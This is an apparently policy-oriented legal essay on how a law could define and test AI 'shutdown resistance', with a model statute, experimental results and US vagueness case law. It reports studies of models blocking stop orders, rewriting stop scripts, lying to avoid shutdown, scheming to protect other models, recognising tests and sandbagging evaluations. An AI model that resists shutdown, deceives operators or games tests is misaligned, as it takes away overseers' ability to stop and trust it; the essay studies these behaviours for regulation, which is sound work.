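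Several people may be entitled to stop the same system, and they may disagree. The simplest rule is that any of them can stop it and none can cancel another's stop. Government officials don't need to be among them. Under Lieu's bill, the government would order the company to stop the system, so the system would never have to recognise a genuine official.

### Refusing in words and refusing in fact

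The wording of the definition can determine whether role-play counts as resisting shutdown. For example, a player in a text adventure orders the ship's computer to power down, and the model playing the computer replies that it has locked the control room and will never surrender the ship. The model meets a definition that covers a system that "refuses to comply", but not one that covers a system that "continues to operate", because the game ends as soon as the player closes the window.

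The exception for fiction must apply only when the model's actions have no real effect. If a model playing a character uses its computer access to edit the file that controls when it stops, the operator loses control just as it would without the story.

"Continues to operate" is also better wording than "takes action to prevent the stop". Some instructions work only if the model complies, such as a message telling it to finish up and exit. An agent that reads the message and carries on has taken no action to prevent the stop, so the second wording would miss it. However, the first wording also covers a program that has frozen. Nobody should go to prison for that, but regulators could reasonably require the company to fix it, since the operator can't stop a frozen program either.

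An agent should not be able to escape the definition by stopping itself after starting something else. The definition should cover copies the agent made and programs it launched, but not every other copy of the same model, since stopping one customer's agent isn't meant to stop everyone's.

### Delay and persuasion

An operator tells an agent to halt while it is moving a customer database to a new format. The agent answers that stopping now will leave half the records unreadable, and then halts. The agent would count as resisting shutdown if the definition covered a system that "delays or discourages" a stop, but not if it covered only a system that "is still operating after the permitted time."

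The narrower wording is better here because the warning is useful, and the operator may well want to hear it before confirming the order. A law that penalised it would give developers a reason to train agents to keep quiet. The time limit is still necessary, because without it an agent could keep working for an hour while raising honest objections, and the operator would have to answer each one.

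The definition should also cover lies that lead an entitled person not to stop the system. Suppose an agent has just read a log showing that the records are safe, but tells the operator that shutting it down would lose them. The operator may never give the order, and so lose the chance to stop the system even though no one has disobeyed an instruction. An investigator can compare what the agent told the operator with the information it had at the time, but language models also make confident mistakes, and it may be difficult to distinguish these from lies.

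### Whether anyone must prove a purpose

A drafter could define resistance by purpose, covering a system that acts "in order to keep itself running", or by effect, covering one that acts "with the effect that it keeps running". The effect wording would forbid a ventilator controller that ignores the off switch while a patient depends on it, or an aircraft controller that ignores one in flight. Both would remain lawful under the purpose wording, because engineers built them to protect people.

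A statute that defines resistance by the system's purpose would miss what is probably the most common way for an ordinary agent to resist shutdown. For example, a coding agent might rewrite its stop script so that it can finish a customer's job. Its purpose, as far as it has one, is to finish the job. Purpose would also be hard to prove. Prosecutors might have to rely on the reasoning that a model wrote out before acting, which may not be a true account of what led to the action.

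Wording that defines resistance by its effect also covers accidents. An agent asked to free disk space might delete an old folder containing the stop script. The operator has still lost the means of stopping it, so a control duty should apply. The mental element can protect people from punishment for such accidents, because a prosecutor would have to prove what the developer or operator knew or disregarded.

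The ventilator needs its own exception. Safety standards for factory machinery already distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing a machine to rest before cutting it. For a ventilator, a proper stop might mean transferring the patient to a backup and then switching off. The U.S. House text leaves room for this, since the Secretary would have to consider backup systems and the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure. The exception must be limited to dangers that the operator described in advance and that a device outside the model's control can detect. Otherwise any agent could keep running by claiming that stopping was dangerous.

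### Whether the system must know that stopping comes first

A model is instructed to complete ten problems and to allow itself to be shut down. At problem seven the operator orders it to stop, but it blocks the order and finishes the set. A law covering any system that continues "after an authorised stop" would include this model. If the law added "where its instructions gave stopping priority over its task", it would no longer cover the model, because the instructions did not say which of the two came first.

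The statute should provide that an authorised stop takes priority over every other instruction, and leave developers to make their systems behave accordingly. With the added requirement that the model was told stopping comes first, a developer could avoid liability by never giving that instruction. The accused would be the person who deployed the model, and that person could have written clearer instructions. The addition has some merit in research, since the model had two conflicting orders and no indication of which mattered more, and a researcher learns more from disobedience to a clear instruction than from a choice between conflicting ones.

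### Three versions of the ban

Once a drafter has defined resistance, the statute could ban systems that can resist, systems that resist more often than a stated rate in specified conditions, or systems that someone trained or adapted to resist. The table shows how each version, without the exceptions above, applies to the seven cases.

| Case | Should the ban cover it? | Able to resist | Resists above a stated rate | Trained or adapted to resist |
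|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted agent that restarts after a crash | No | Covered | Not covered if the test uses real stop orders | Not covered |
| Ventilator or aircraft controller that refuses an unsafe stop | No | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Model with conflicting instructions that blocks a stop | Yes | Covered | Covered only if the test includes the conflict | Missed |
| Model that argues but complies | No | Covered if it has suitable tools | Not covered | Not covered |
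| Model playing a part in fiction | No | Covered only if it has suitable tools | Covered if testers count words | Covered if someone trained it for the part |
| Agent that ignores an impostor | No | Covered | Covered if the test includes impostors | Covered if someone trained it to ignore them |
| Ordinary malware | No, other laws apply | Not covered without AI | Not covered without AI | Not covered without AI |

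The ability version is the broadest because stopping a program is an ordinary computer operation. An operator stops an agent by ending a process, running a script or withdrawing access to an account. To undo this, the agent needs to edit a file, schedule a task or start a second process, all of which a competent programming agent does routinely. Making a customer's web server restart after a power failure takes almost the same skill the agent would need to make itself restart after a stop. The phrase "subverting shutdown commands", which the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders used in September, therefore probably covers every capable programming agent with enough access to its own machine.

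A definition based on how often a system resists is much better suited to the worry that ordinary agents might resist unasked. A statute might forbid anyone to operate a system that resists more than 1 in 1,000 authorised stops in a prescribed test. This would leave most programming agents lawful, but a heavily used system could still ignore many stops without exceeding the limit. The test would also miss a model trained to obey until it sees a secret phrase, because testers who don't know the phrase would record a rate of zero. It would miss AI worms too, because their creators would not submit them for testing.

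A rate limit also requires a rule for counting. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) had a language model score each response at 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 according to how clearly it showed a behaviour, and then averaged the scores. That suits research, but an average of 0.2 could mean that 20 of 100 responses showed the behaviour clearly or that all 100 hinted at it faintly, so a statute should count only failed shutdown attempts.

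The training version covers the secret phrase and the worm, because someone built the resistance in, but it misses resistance that nobody intended. Ye and colleagues produced 6,575 training sets that were meant to look ordinary but caused one of eight unwanted behaviours, including resisting shutdown. When machine-learning researchers examined a sample covering various behaviours, they picked the right side effect in 63% of trials, against 50% for guessing. A developer could therefore inspect its training data in good faith and still not foresee the effect. The team searched for such data deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often a normal company would use it by accident.

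A drafter could write the statute to cover anyone who trains a system "in a way that causes it to resist", but that would punish developers for side effects that experts predict barely better than chance. A duty to screen training data would be fairer. A leading language model predicted the side effect 86% of the time on the same sample as the experts, so courts might eventually expect developers to use such a model for screening.

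### Limiting "able" to what survives the safeguards

Supporters of the ability version can reply that the law could define "able" more narrowly, to cover only an ability that remains after the developer's safeguards are in place. A programming agent would then be lawful if its developer had trained it not to touch its shutdown controls or had put those controls out of its reach.

This helps a good deal, but those two safeguards behave differently. Training a model to decline certain requests puts the safeguard in the weights, where people can defeat it by jailbreaking, or wording a request so that the model drops its restrictions. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, an unofficial summary of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, reports that the government's tests would match or exceed real-world jailbreaking techniques. If a prosecutor may use attacks stronger than any seen in practice, few trained refusals will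 survive, and a developer could break the law because someone discovered a new jailbreak. The statute would have to limit the time, money and access available to the tester.

Jailbreaking is also the wrong test for this purpose. It shows that a determined user can make an agent disable its stop script, but a user with that much access could often disable the script without the agent's help. A legislature wants to know whether the agent can prevent a shutdown when nobody asked it to, and that depends mostly on its permissions and on where the controls are.

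Testers should examine the whole deployed system, with its real tools and permissions, and try to get it to defeat the shutdown mechanism. If that mechanism runs on another machine that the agent can't reach, no prompt will get the agent to defeat it. This test gives "able" a sensible meaning for a hosted system, but the law then regulates the controls more than the model and comes close to imposing a duty to maintain those controls.

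The limit doesn't work for open-weight models, because people who download them can remove the safeguards. A law that tests a model with the publisher's safeguards in place doesn't account for their removal, but one that tests it without them bans nearly every open model that can write code. No wording of "able" avoids that choice, so a legislature has to decide whether to ban those models and state its decision openly.

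### Leaving the detail to a regulator

A sixty-second shutdown limit may be too long for a trading agent and far too short for a chemical plant. A regulator could set different limits for different machines, specify how a stop channel should check a password, describe a safe handover for a ventilator, and revise the test when developers learn to train systems to pass it. Congress would need years to make such changes, and most legislators don't want to debate them.

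The drawback is that the regulator decides much of what the law forbids. It could weaken the ban without a legislative vote, and the companies with the most engineers to send to its meetings would have the most influence over the standard. Small developers might also have to pay consultants to tell them whether they were breaking the law. Delegating so much of the definition of a criminal offence also raises a constitutional question.

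The yearly revisions in Lieu's U.S. House bill apply to which companies and systems are covered, but not to "covered incident" or "loss-of-control scenario", the terms that define the behaviour. This is odd, because the definition of the behaviour is the part most likely to need technical revision.

A better statute would define the main elements itself, including who may order a stop and the rule that a stop takes priority, and leave time limits, channels and test conditions to the regulator. It should also contain default values, so that the ban works even if the regulator does nothing, and apply the standard in force when each person acted.

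### A working definition

The following wording is illustrative and is not taken from any bill. It defines the behaviour by its result and would fit both the European-style and the British-style offence.

> (1) An AI system resists shutdown if the system, a copy it made or a program it started (a) is still operating contrary to an authorised stop when the permitted time ends; or (b) later resumes operating contrary to the stop without the consent of the person who gave the stop.
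>
> (2) An AI system also resists shutdown if it (a) without permission from a person entitled to stop it, disables or weakens a means of stopping it; or (b) gives such a person false information that is contradicted by information the system already had and that leads the person not to stop it.
>
> (3) An authorised stop is an instruction to stop, pause, limit or replace a system that a person entitled to stop it gives through a channel set up for that purpose. A person who has no access to such a channel may use any ordinary means of ending a program.
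>
> (4) The persons entitled to stop a system are its operator, a developer that hosts it, the owner of the computer on which it runs, and anyone they authorise. An authorised stop takes priority over every other instruction.
>
> (5) The permitted time is 60 seconds, unless the regulator sets another time for systems of that kind.
>
> (6) A system does not resist shutdown by (a) arguing against a stop but complying within the permitted time; (b) producing fiction or other words that do not affect whether anyone can stop it; or (c) continuing a function while an immediate stop would endanger life, if the operator described the danger in writing beforehand, a device that the system cannot alter detects it, and the system stops or hands over control as soon as it safely can.
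>
> (7) It is not necessary to prove that the system had a purpose.

Under this definition, an agent that could block a shutdown but never does is lawful. Anyone who expects the first serious failure to be irreversible will think this too weak. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could also go into service before anyone had evidence that it resists shutdown.

Some of the wording would cause disputes. Paragraph (2) treats a confident mistake as resistance if the system had the correct information, and a long log will nearly always contain something that contradicts the mistake. Paragraph (4) lets a cloud company stop a customer's agent during a billing dispute, and the agent must not resist even if the company is breaking its contract. Under paragraph (6), an operator could describe dangers so broadly that its system almost never had to stop, unless the regulator reviewed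 the descriptions.

Open weights remain a problem too, since the definition does not cover a model merely because nobody can stop every copy.

The definition also misses a system that people can stop but don't dare to. If a company lets an agent run its payroll, orders and customer accounts for two years, and nobody remembers how to do the work without it, the managers may refuse to shut it down, even though the agent never blocked a command or lied. A duty to keep a working backup would address that danger better than any definition of resistance.

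## Testing whether a model has the forbidden capability

An investigator can prove from server logs that a system was still running sixty seconds after an authorised stop. To act before a real stop command fails, a legislature has to rely on tests in which someone gives a model a task and an order to stop, then records what it does. Researchers have run more than 150,000 such trials since 2025. The same model can resist in nearly every trial or in almost none, depending on how the tester words the instructions. If a statute forbids "a model that resists shutdown in testing", whether someone has broken the law therefore depends on the tester's wording.

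### What a court or a regulator would accept

In an American federal court, an expert would have to present the test results, and the judge would first decide whether the expert's method was reliable enough for a jury to hear. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge considers whether others can test the method, whether specialists have reviewed and accepted it, how often it gives the wrong answer, and whether standards control its use. Shutdown tests are fairly easy to repeat if someone has kept the exact model version, the prompts and the surrounding software. They are weak on standards because each research group counts failures in its own way. Their error rate is also unknown, because measuring it would require knowing how the tested models behave in ordinary use.

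A regulator has more freedom. It can usually consider a developer's own test reports, and a statute could let it delay a release because of a risk, without proof that anyone committed an offence. The developer could still challenge the decision in court, where the regulator would have to explain why it trusted the test.

### Palisade's experiments

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, ran the best-known experiments in 2025. It gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would trigger a shutdown. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. *Existential Indifference*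 (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in total.

Those high rates come from trials without an instruction to permit the shutdown. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Palisade then specified that the model should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when Palisade added that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction."

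Yet Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter wording raised Grok 4's rate of resisting shutdown from 93% to 97%. The instruction's position probably explains the difference. Palisade tested it in both the user's message and the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, and models resisted more often when it was in the system prompt. This complicates a legal test, because a company deploying an agent would naturally put its shutdown rule in the system prompt.

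### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team asked whether the models were pursuing their own survival or were just unsure which instruction took priority. They rebuilt the experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran 1,000 trials of each version. They counted failures more strictly than Palisade, recording one whenever the model didn't immediately make the request that would shut it down, even if it complied a moment later.

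| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trials that failed |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 93% |
| It might get a shutdown message and must comply | 16% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 0% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 0% |
| Nothing in advance, but the order comes after the task is finished | 0% |

With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also had no failures in 500 trials each. The DeepMind researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour in this experiment and that it gave little evidence of a survival drive. But they wrote that resistance might return in a modified version of the experiment, and that an agent that misreads unclear instructions could still do harm by accident.

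Palisade replied that ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation", since some models kept resisting after it tried to remove the ambiguity. It thinks the most likely cause is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards results and may have taught some models to put finishing a task ahead of following instructions. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own setup, they worked less well than the team's prompts. Both explanations can be true, because a model with a strong habit of finishing tasks will tend to keep working when it is unclear which instruction takes priority.

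A statute that defines resistance by its effect doesn't need to settle this dispute, but it matters a great deal for test design. Operators often write vague instructions, so a test that used only clear ones would measure only the model's best behavior. The law should require trials with both kinds of instructions and a separate resistance rate for each. It is also unclear how long clearer instructions would keep a model from resisting. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication, ends with the question of whether resistance could return under more pressure even without an obvious ambiguity.

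Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that such results support predictions of catastrophe, points out that Palisade used a single task in which nothing harmful could happen, and that the resistance left after clearer instructions came mostly from one model. The task's harmlessness doesn't matter to a legislator who only wants ordinary agents to stop when told, but a defence lawyer would stress that Palisade used only one task. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of two other well-known studies, which put models in artificial crises and gave them strong goals, and grades both as weak positive evidence of self-preservation.

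### Results for newer models

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, deal with the single-task problem by reusing records of agents' sessions. They cut a record at some point, insert an order to stop, and see how a model responds. The model can request a check of the order's digital signature to tell a real operator from an impostor. The team tested seven models on 50 jobs from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, which are standard sets of programming tasks, and SWE-chat, which contains sessions recorded from real developers. They used six wordings of the order at ten points in each job, for 63,000 trials in all.

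| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Fake orders obeyed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% | 12 |
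| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% | 23.0% | 1 |

The percentages show how often each model failed to comply with a genuine order. Most are far below Palisade's, though the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The rates still vary enough to decide a case, since under a law with a 1% limit, Qwen would pass on SWE-bench and fail on Terminal-Bench. The wording of the order also matters. In the SWE-chat sessions, the seven models' combined failure rate was 2.7% after a plain request to stop, but 0.3% when they were told that the task had been cancelled. Qwen's rate after a plain request was 18.2%.

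Checking the order's signature made models much more likely to obey, but didn't guarantee it. In the SWE-chat sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after the check had confirmed that the order was genuine. Some models gave unfinished work as their reason. Others agreed to stop, without asking for more time, but chose the option for postponing the shutdown. Biyani and colleagues counted this second kind of response as non-compliance, and it makes up 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures whose reasons they classified. A court applying a sixty-second limit might not treat all of these responses as violations.

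The last two columns show why a test also needs fake orders to stop. Without a signature check, Fable 5 ignored 23% of genuine orders on Terminal-Bench, but it also ignored 31 of 32 fakes hidden in files and query results. Gemini obeyed nearly all genuine orders and most of the fakes. If the law counted only disobedience, developers could pass the test by training models to stop whenever anyone tells them to.

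This method misses some kinds of resistance in the working definition. Because it begins when the order arrives, an agent that lied to its operator to prevent the order would score perfectly. The trials also block the model's commands and record its stated decision to stop, without confirming that a running program has ended. A legal test would need a second part that uses live controls in an isolated copy of the deployed system.

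The working definition would have to add "or another AI system" to cover models that protect other models. In another 2026 study, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested whether models would do this. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash did so in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model. A Google DeepMind team had found in separate work that scheming almost disappeared once they removed prompt language stressing the importance of a goal, but Dawn Song of the Berkeley group told Fortune that her team's prompts contained no such language.

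### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent trials and the model never resists. If its true rate of resistance is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible rate to be the *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is called the 95% upper bound. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

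Three hundred trials without a failure therefore rule out failure rates above about 1%. The table shows how many failures could still occur if customers gave a model a million stop commands a day.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Failures a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% | 140,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

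DeepMind's 1,000 perfect trials with Gemini (third row) are good evidence that clearer instructions helped, but they would be almost worthless for showing that a popular product is safe. Showing that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and even that rate would mean about ten failures a day. Smaller tests are still useful. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) studied other misbehaviour, such as covert sabotage, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* and ran each scenario 20 times per model. They say this is enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models by how often they do it.

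Small tests easily miss rare behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an experiment by the evaluator Apollo Research in which the Astra model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. If a model resisted shutdown at that rate, a test of 300 runs would miss it about 60% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. In the *ShutdownMod* experiment, four models had no failures in 3,000 SWE-chat trials each, which would put the upper bound at 0.1%. But those trials came from only 50 recorded sessions. If a model's behaviour depended entirely on the session, the experiment would amount to 50 trials, and the bound would be about 6%. The right bound is probably between the two. Biyani and colleagues allow for this by treating each job as one unit when they estimate their margins of error, and a regulator should require the same.

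### "Never", "able to" and "at a rate above"

One failed trial is enough to prove that a model sometimes resists shutdown, but no number of trials can prove that it never does. If a statute requires developers to certify that their model "never" prevents a shutdown, they can't honestly sign, because they would be guessing.

If a statute bans any model "able to" resist shutdown, a prosecutor needs only one repeatable demonstration to prove the capability. The developer can't disprove it by showing that a thousand attempts failed, because a more skilful tester might have succeeded. The defence is workable only if the statute limits the time, tools and access a tester may use.

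If the statute bans failures "at a rate above" a set limit, either side can prove its case, but many results will prove neither. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, a developer needs 3,000 trials without a failure to show at the 95% level that its model is below the limit. If the model is exactly at the limit, 3,000 trials will produce three failures on average, and eight or more only about 1% of the time, so eight failures are strong evidence of a violation. One to seven failures prove neither case, and the statute has to specify who loses. A licensing law could reasonably make the developer run more trials, but in a criminal case the doubt should favour the accused.

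Requiring a perfect score also fails many good models. A model that resists once in 2,000 stops is well within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. With 20,000 trials and up to 12 failures allowed, the same model passes about 79% of the time, while a model exactly at the limit passes only about 4% of the time. Larger tests are fairer to developers and safer for the public, but the extra cost is hardest on small firms.

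### When a clean result misleads

Even a very large test covers only the situations its designers thought of. Lynch and colleagues warn that a model's low rate of a behaviour may mean only that they hadn't found the setup most likely to bring it out. Small changes to a test's instructions can greatly change the measured rate. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. According to OpenAI, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

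A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose contributors include UK government researchers, explains that this can bias results in either direction, since the model may behave well because it is being checked or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The second effect may explain some of the resistance to shutdown seen in 2025. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini considered in 33% of its failed trials whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When it received an advance warning, it failed less often, but it considered this possibility in 89% of the remaining failures.

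Current models commonly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of a test in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Partly for that reason, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a much lower figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation.

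Both figures count only what a model writes down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier findings that models, when asked, can tell tests from real use well above chance. A model may also behave more safely because of what it learned about tests in training, even when it writes nothing about being tested. But the paper also cites an experiment with open-weight models in which adding or removing written remarks about a test changed their answers little, if at all. A regulator therefore shouldn't discard every result in which a model mentions a test. It could compare trials with and without such remarks, as OpenAI did when it replayed its employees' coding tasks. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than its predecessor, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model seemed aware of a test.

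Building tests from real work can also make them look less like tests. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge how likely each transcript was to be a test. With the shutdown order included, the SWE-chat sessions scored 0.79 on average, against about 0.95 and 0.98 for the two benchmarks. Genuine transcripts from a separate collection scored 0.81, so the judges rated the modified sessions about as natural as real use. However, a model under test might detect signs that these judges missed.

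Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could perform badly in an evaluation without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. The finding doesn't show that the model does so without being told to. But a dishonest developer could give the instruction, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to run cleanly in the laboratory. The model would then appear unable to resist shutdown, and so appear to comply with a law that bans the ability. Inspectors should be able to see every instruction the model receives during the test and compare its results with its performance on similar tasks unrelated to shutdown.

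### Training after the test

A test result applies only to the weights that were tested, and further training changes them. Ye and colleagues produced ordinary-looking training data that could make a model resist shutdown as a side effect, and many of their data sets had similar effects on models of other families and sizes. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) tested this more directly by training a model on single question-and-answer exchanges, some of which explained why its continued operation mattered. The model then argued for keeping itself running in longer conversations about shutdown and replacement, which weren't in the training data.

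That model might well pass a legal test, because the working definition allows a model to argue as long as it stops. Both experiments also added a tendency rather than restoring one that a developer had trained away. But fine-tuning may restore suppressed tendencies too, so a certificate should cover only the weights that were tested. Otherwise a company could train a model to stop reliably, pass the test in March, fine-tune the model on customer data in April, and sell the new version under the old certificate.

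For open weights, anyone can do that later training. The law should therefore let testers fine-tune an open-weight model too, within a fixed budget.

### Specifying the test in law

The statute should list what the test has to settle, and a regulator can supply the details. The values below are illustrative and assume a limit of 1 failure in 1,000.

| Matter to settle | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
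| System | The version customers use, with its real tools, permissions and system prompt. The developer keeps a copy for retesting. |
| Scenarios | Recent real jobs of the kind the system does, interrupted at random points, plus live trials of the shutdown controls. |
| Prompts | Several wordings of the stop order. Half the trials state that stopping takes priority and half leave it unsaid. The regulator also sends fake orders and reports them separately. |
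| Permitted modification | None for a hosted system. For open weights, fine-tuning up to a stated cost. |
| Failure | The system is still operating when the permitted time ends, whatever it wrote. |
| Trials and pass mark | 20,000 trials, each from a different job, with no more than 12 failures. |
| Tester | An accredited body that the regulator assigns and the developer pays. |
| Renewal | Every year, and after any further training or any change to the tools, permissions or shutdown controls. |

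A model can meet an overall pass mark and still have a serious weakness. If it fails 12 of 20,000 trials, its overall result is excellent, but if all 12 failures come from the 100 trials that involved an emergency, it fails 12% of the time in emergencies. The regulator should therefore set a separate pass mark for the situations where a failure to shut down would do the most damage, with enough trials of each to measure the failure rate reliably.

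The developer shouldn't be able to choose the tester or repeat the test in private until the model passes. If a model resists 1% of the time, about one in twenty 300-trial tests will show no resistance, so a developer that ran twenty tests would have nearly a two-in-three chance of getting at least one such result. The law can prevent this by requiring the developer to register each official test before it starts and submit every result. Practice tests should stay legal, because developers need them to find and fix faults.

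Outside testers need guaranteed time and access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. It cited the short period as another reason for caution about its results. A statute could require developers to give testers at least several weeks with a model and, under confidentiality rules, access to its reasoning.

The exact prompts should stay secret until the test is over, because developers might otherwise train their models on them. Even secret scenarios become less reliable over time, since transcripts leak and end up in later training data. The regulator can easily replace them by drawing new jobs from recent sessions, as the *ShutdownMod* method allows. Each renewal would then use new scenarios, and the regulator could rerun some of the old trials to find out whether the model had improved or had only learned the old test.

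## Meeting the courts' demands on clarity, knowledge and free speech

Suppose a developer's model ignores 15 stop orders in an official test that allows 12, and federal prosecutors charge the company with possessing an illegal system. Its lawyers will attack the statute before they dispute the test. They will probably argue first that the statute's wording is too vague, then that nobody at the company knew enough to be guilty, and finally that the law restricts speech. Owners of older models will add that Congress can't order them to destroy lawful property without paying for it. American courts haven't ruled on a ban of this kind, so the best guides are cases about pipes, rifles and encryption software.

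### How clear a criminal law has to be

Under the constitutional guarantee of due process, a court can strike down a law as vague if the law does not give ordinary people a fair chance to know what it forbids, or if it gives police, judges and juries so little guidance that they decide for themselves whom to punish. The usual starting point is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). An Illinois village required a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery and pipes, sued before the village had enforced the rule against it.

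The justices ruled against the shop. They held that "designed for use" was clear enough because it referred to features the manufacturer had given the item. "Marketed for use" was clearer still, since a shop can hardly market goods for a purpose without intending it. They also said that some laws need to be clearer than others. Economic rules can be less precise, because businesses can study them in advance and ask officials what they mean. So can laws that carry civil rather than criminal penalties. Requiring knowledge also helps, because people who know they are doing the forbidden thing have had some warning. The strictest test applies to laws that may deter protected speech.

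In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Chicago law that let police order people to move on if they stood around "with no apparent purpose" in the company of a suspected gang member. The plurality contrasted it with the Illinois business ordinance because Chicago's law was criminal, had no mental element and covered far more than business. A law can still survive this stricter review. Rice observes in *Reforming Variable Vagueness* that the review "hardly amounts to" a strong presumption against a law.

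Two later cases matter more for AI. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing a crime, estimate its risk, and decide how much risk was enough. The Court had tried to find a workable standard in four earlier cases and gave up. It also rejected the idea that a vague law survives just because some conduct clearly falls within it, so legislators can rely much less on *Hoffman Estates*.

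*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended *Johnson* to a similar phrase in a deportation case. Deportation is a civil matter, but four justices applied the criminal standard because the consequence was so severe. Justice Gorsuch, the fifth vote, doubted that courts should apply a looser standard to civil laws. A drafter therefore can't rely on the label "civil" to secure a looser standard for a penalty that would dissolve a company, which the Sanders–Casar bill proposes.

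### Three wordings under the vagueness test

A charge that rested only on "could lead to superintelligence" would probably fail. The phrase has both of the defects in *Johnson*, since a jury would have to estimate how likely a model's trait is to produce superintelligence and then decide how likely is too likely. The estimate would be harder than in *Johnson*, where judges could draw on long experience with burglaries, because nobody has seen a superintelligence or knows which abilities produce one. Adding "knowingly" wouldn't help much, because people can't know that they have violated a standard that nobody has defined. Deleting the phrase and keeping only the bill's list of characteristics would fix the problem, but the ban would then miss dangers that the drafters didn't foresee.

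"Able to subvert shutdown" is in a better position because it is so broad. It is unclear whether an agent that argues or delays "subverts" shutdown, and whether an agent is "able" to do so depends on how hard the tester tries. But a court could read the phrase to cover any agent that can edit its own stop script, and that reading would be clear. In *Hoffman Estates*, the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that if a state court read the village's ordinance to cover every pipe, a seller of corncob pipes couldn't call it vague and could argue only that the village never meant to cover him. The Court also thought it rational to regulate goods with both lawful and unlawful uses.

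Arbitrary enforcement would still be a danger. If almost every competent coding agent is illegal, prosecutors choose which developers to charge, and might choose those the administration dislikes. The Court refused to strike down the Illinois ordinance on that ground before anyone had enforced it, but a developer could make a much stronger argument after two years in which prosecutors had charged only unpopular companies.

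Defining resistance by its result answers most of these objections, but it leaves a system that is able to resist lawful until it does.

A limit of 12 failures in 20,000 official trials is about as clear as a speed limit. But a developer, unlike a driver with a speedometer, can't be sure of the result before the regulator runs the test, and chance alone may push a borderline model from 12 failures to 13. The offence should therefore be keeping a system in service after it fails the official test. This rule would not cover a model that behaves well in the tested situations but resists shutdown in others.

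In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernández (2025) calls for numerical thresholds for the abilities that come before a catastrophe. She compares them to nuclear safeguards, which treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. The comparison is useful, but it makes AI tests look more objective than they are. Unlike the weight of plutonium, a model's failure rate depends on the tester's wording, so the law or the regulator has to specify the test along with the number.

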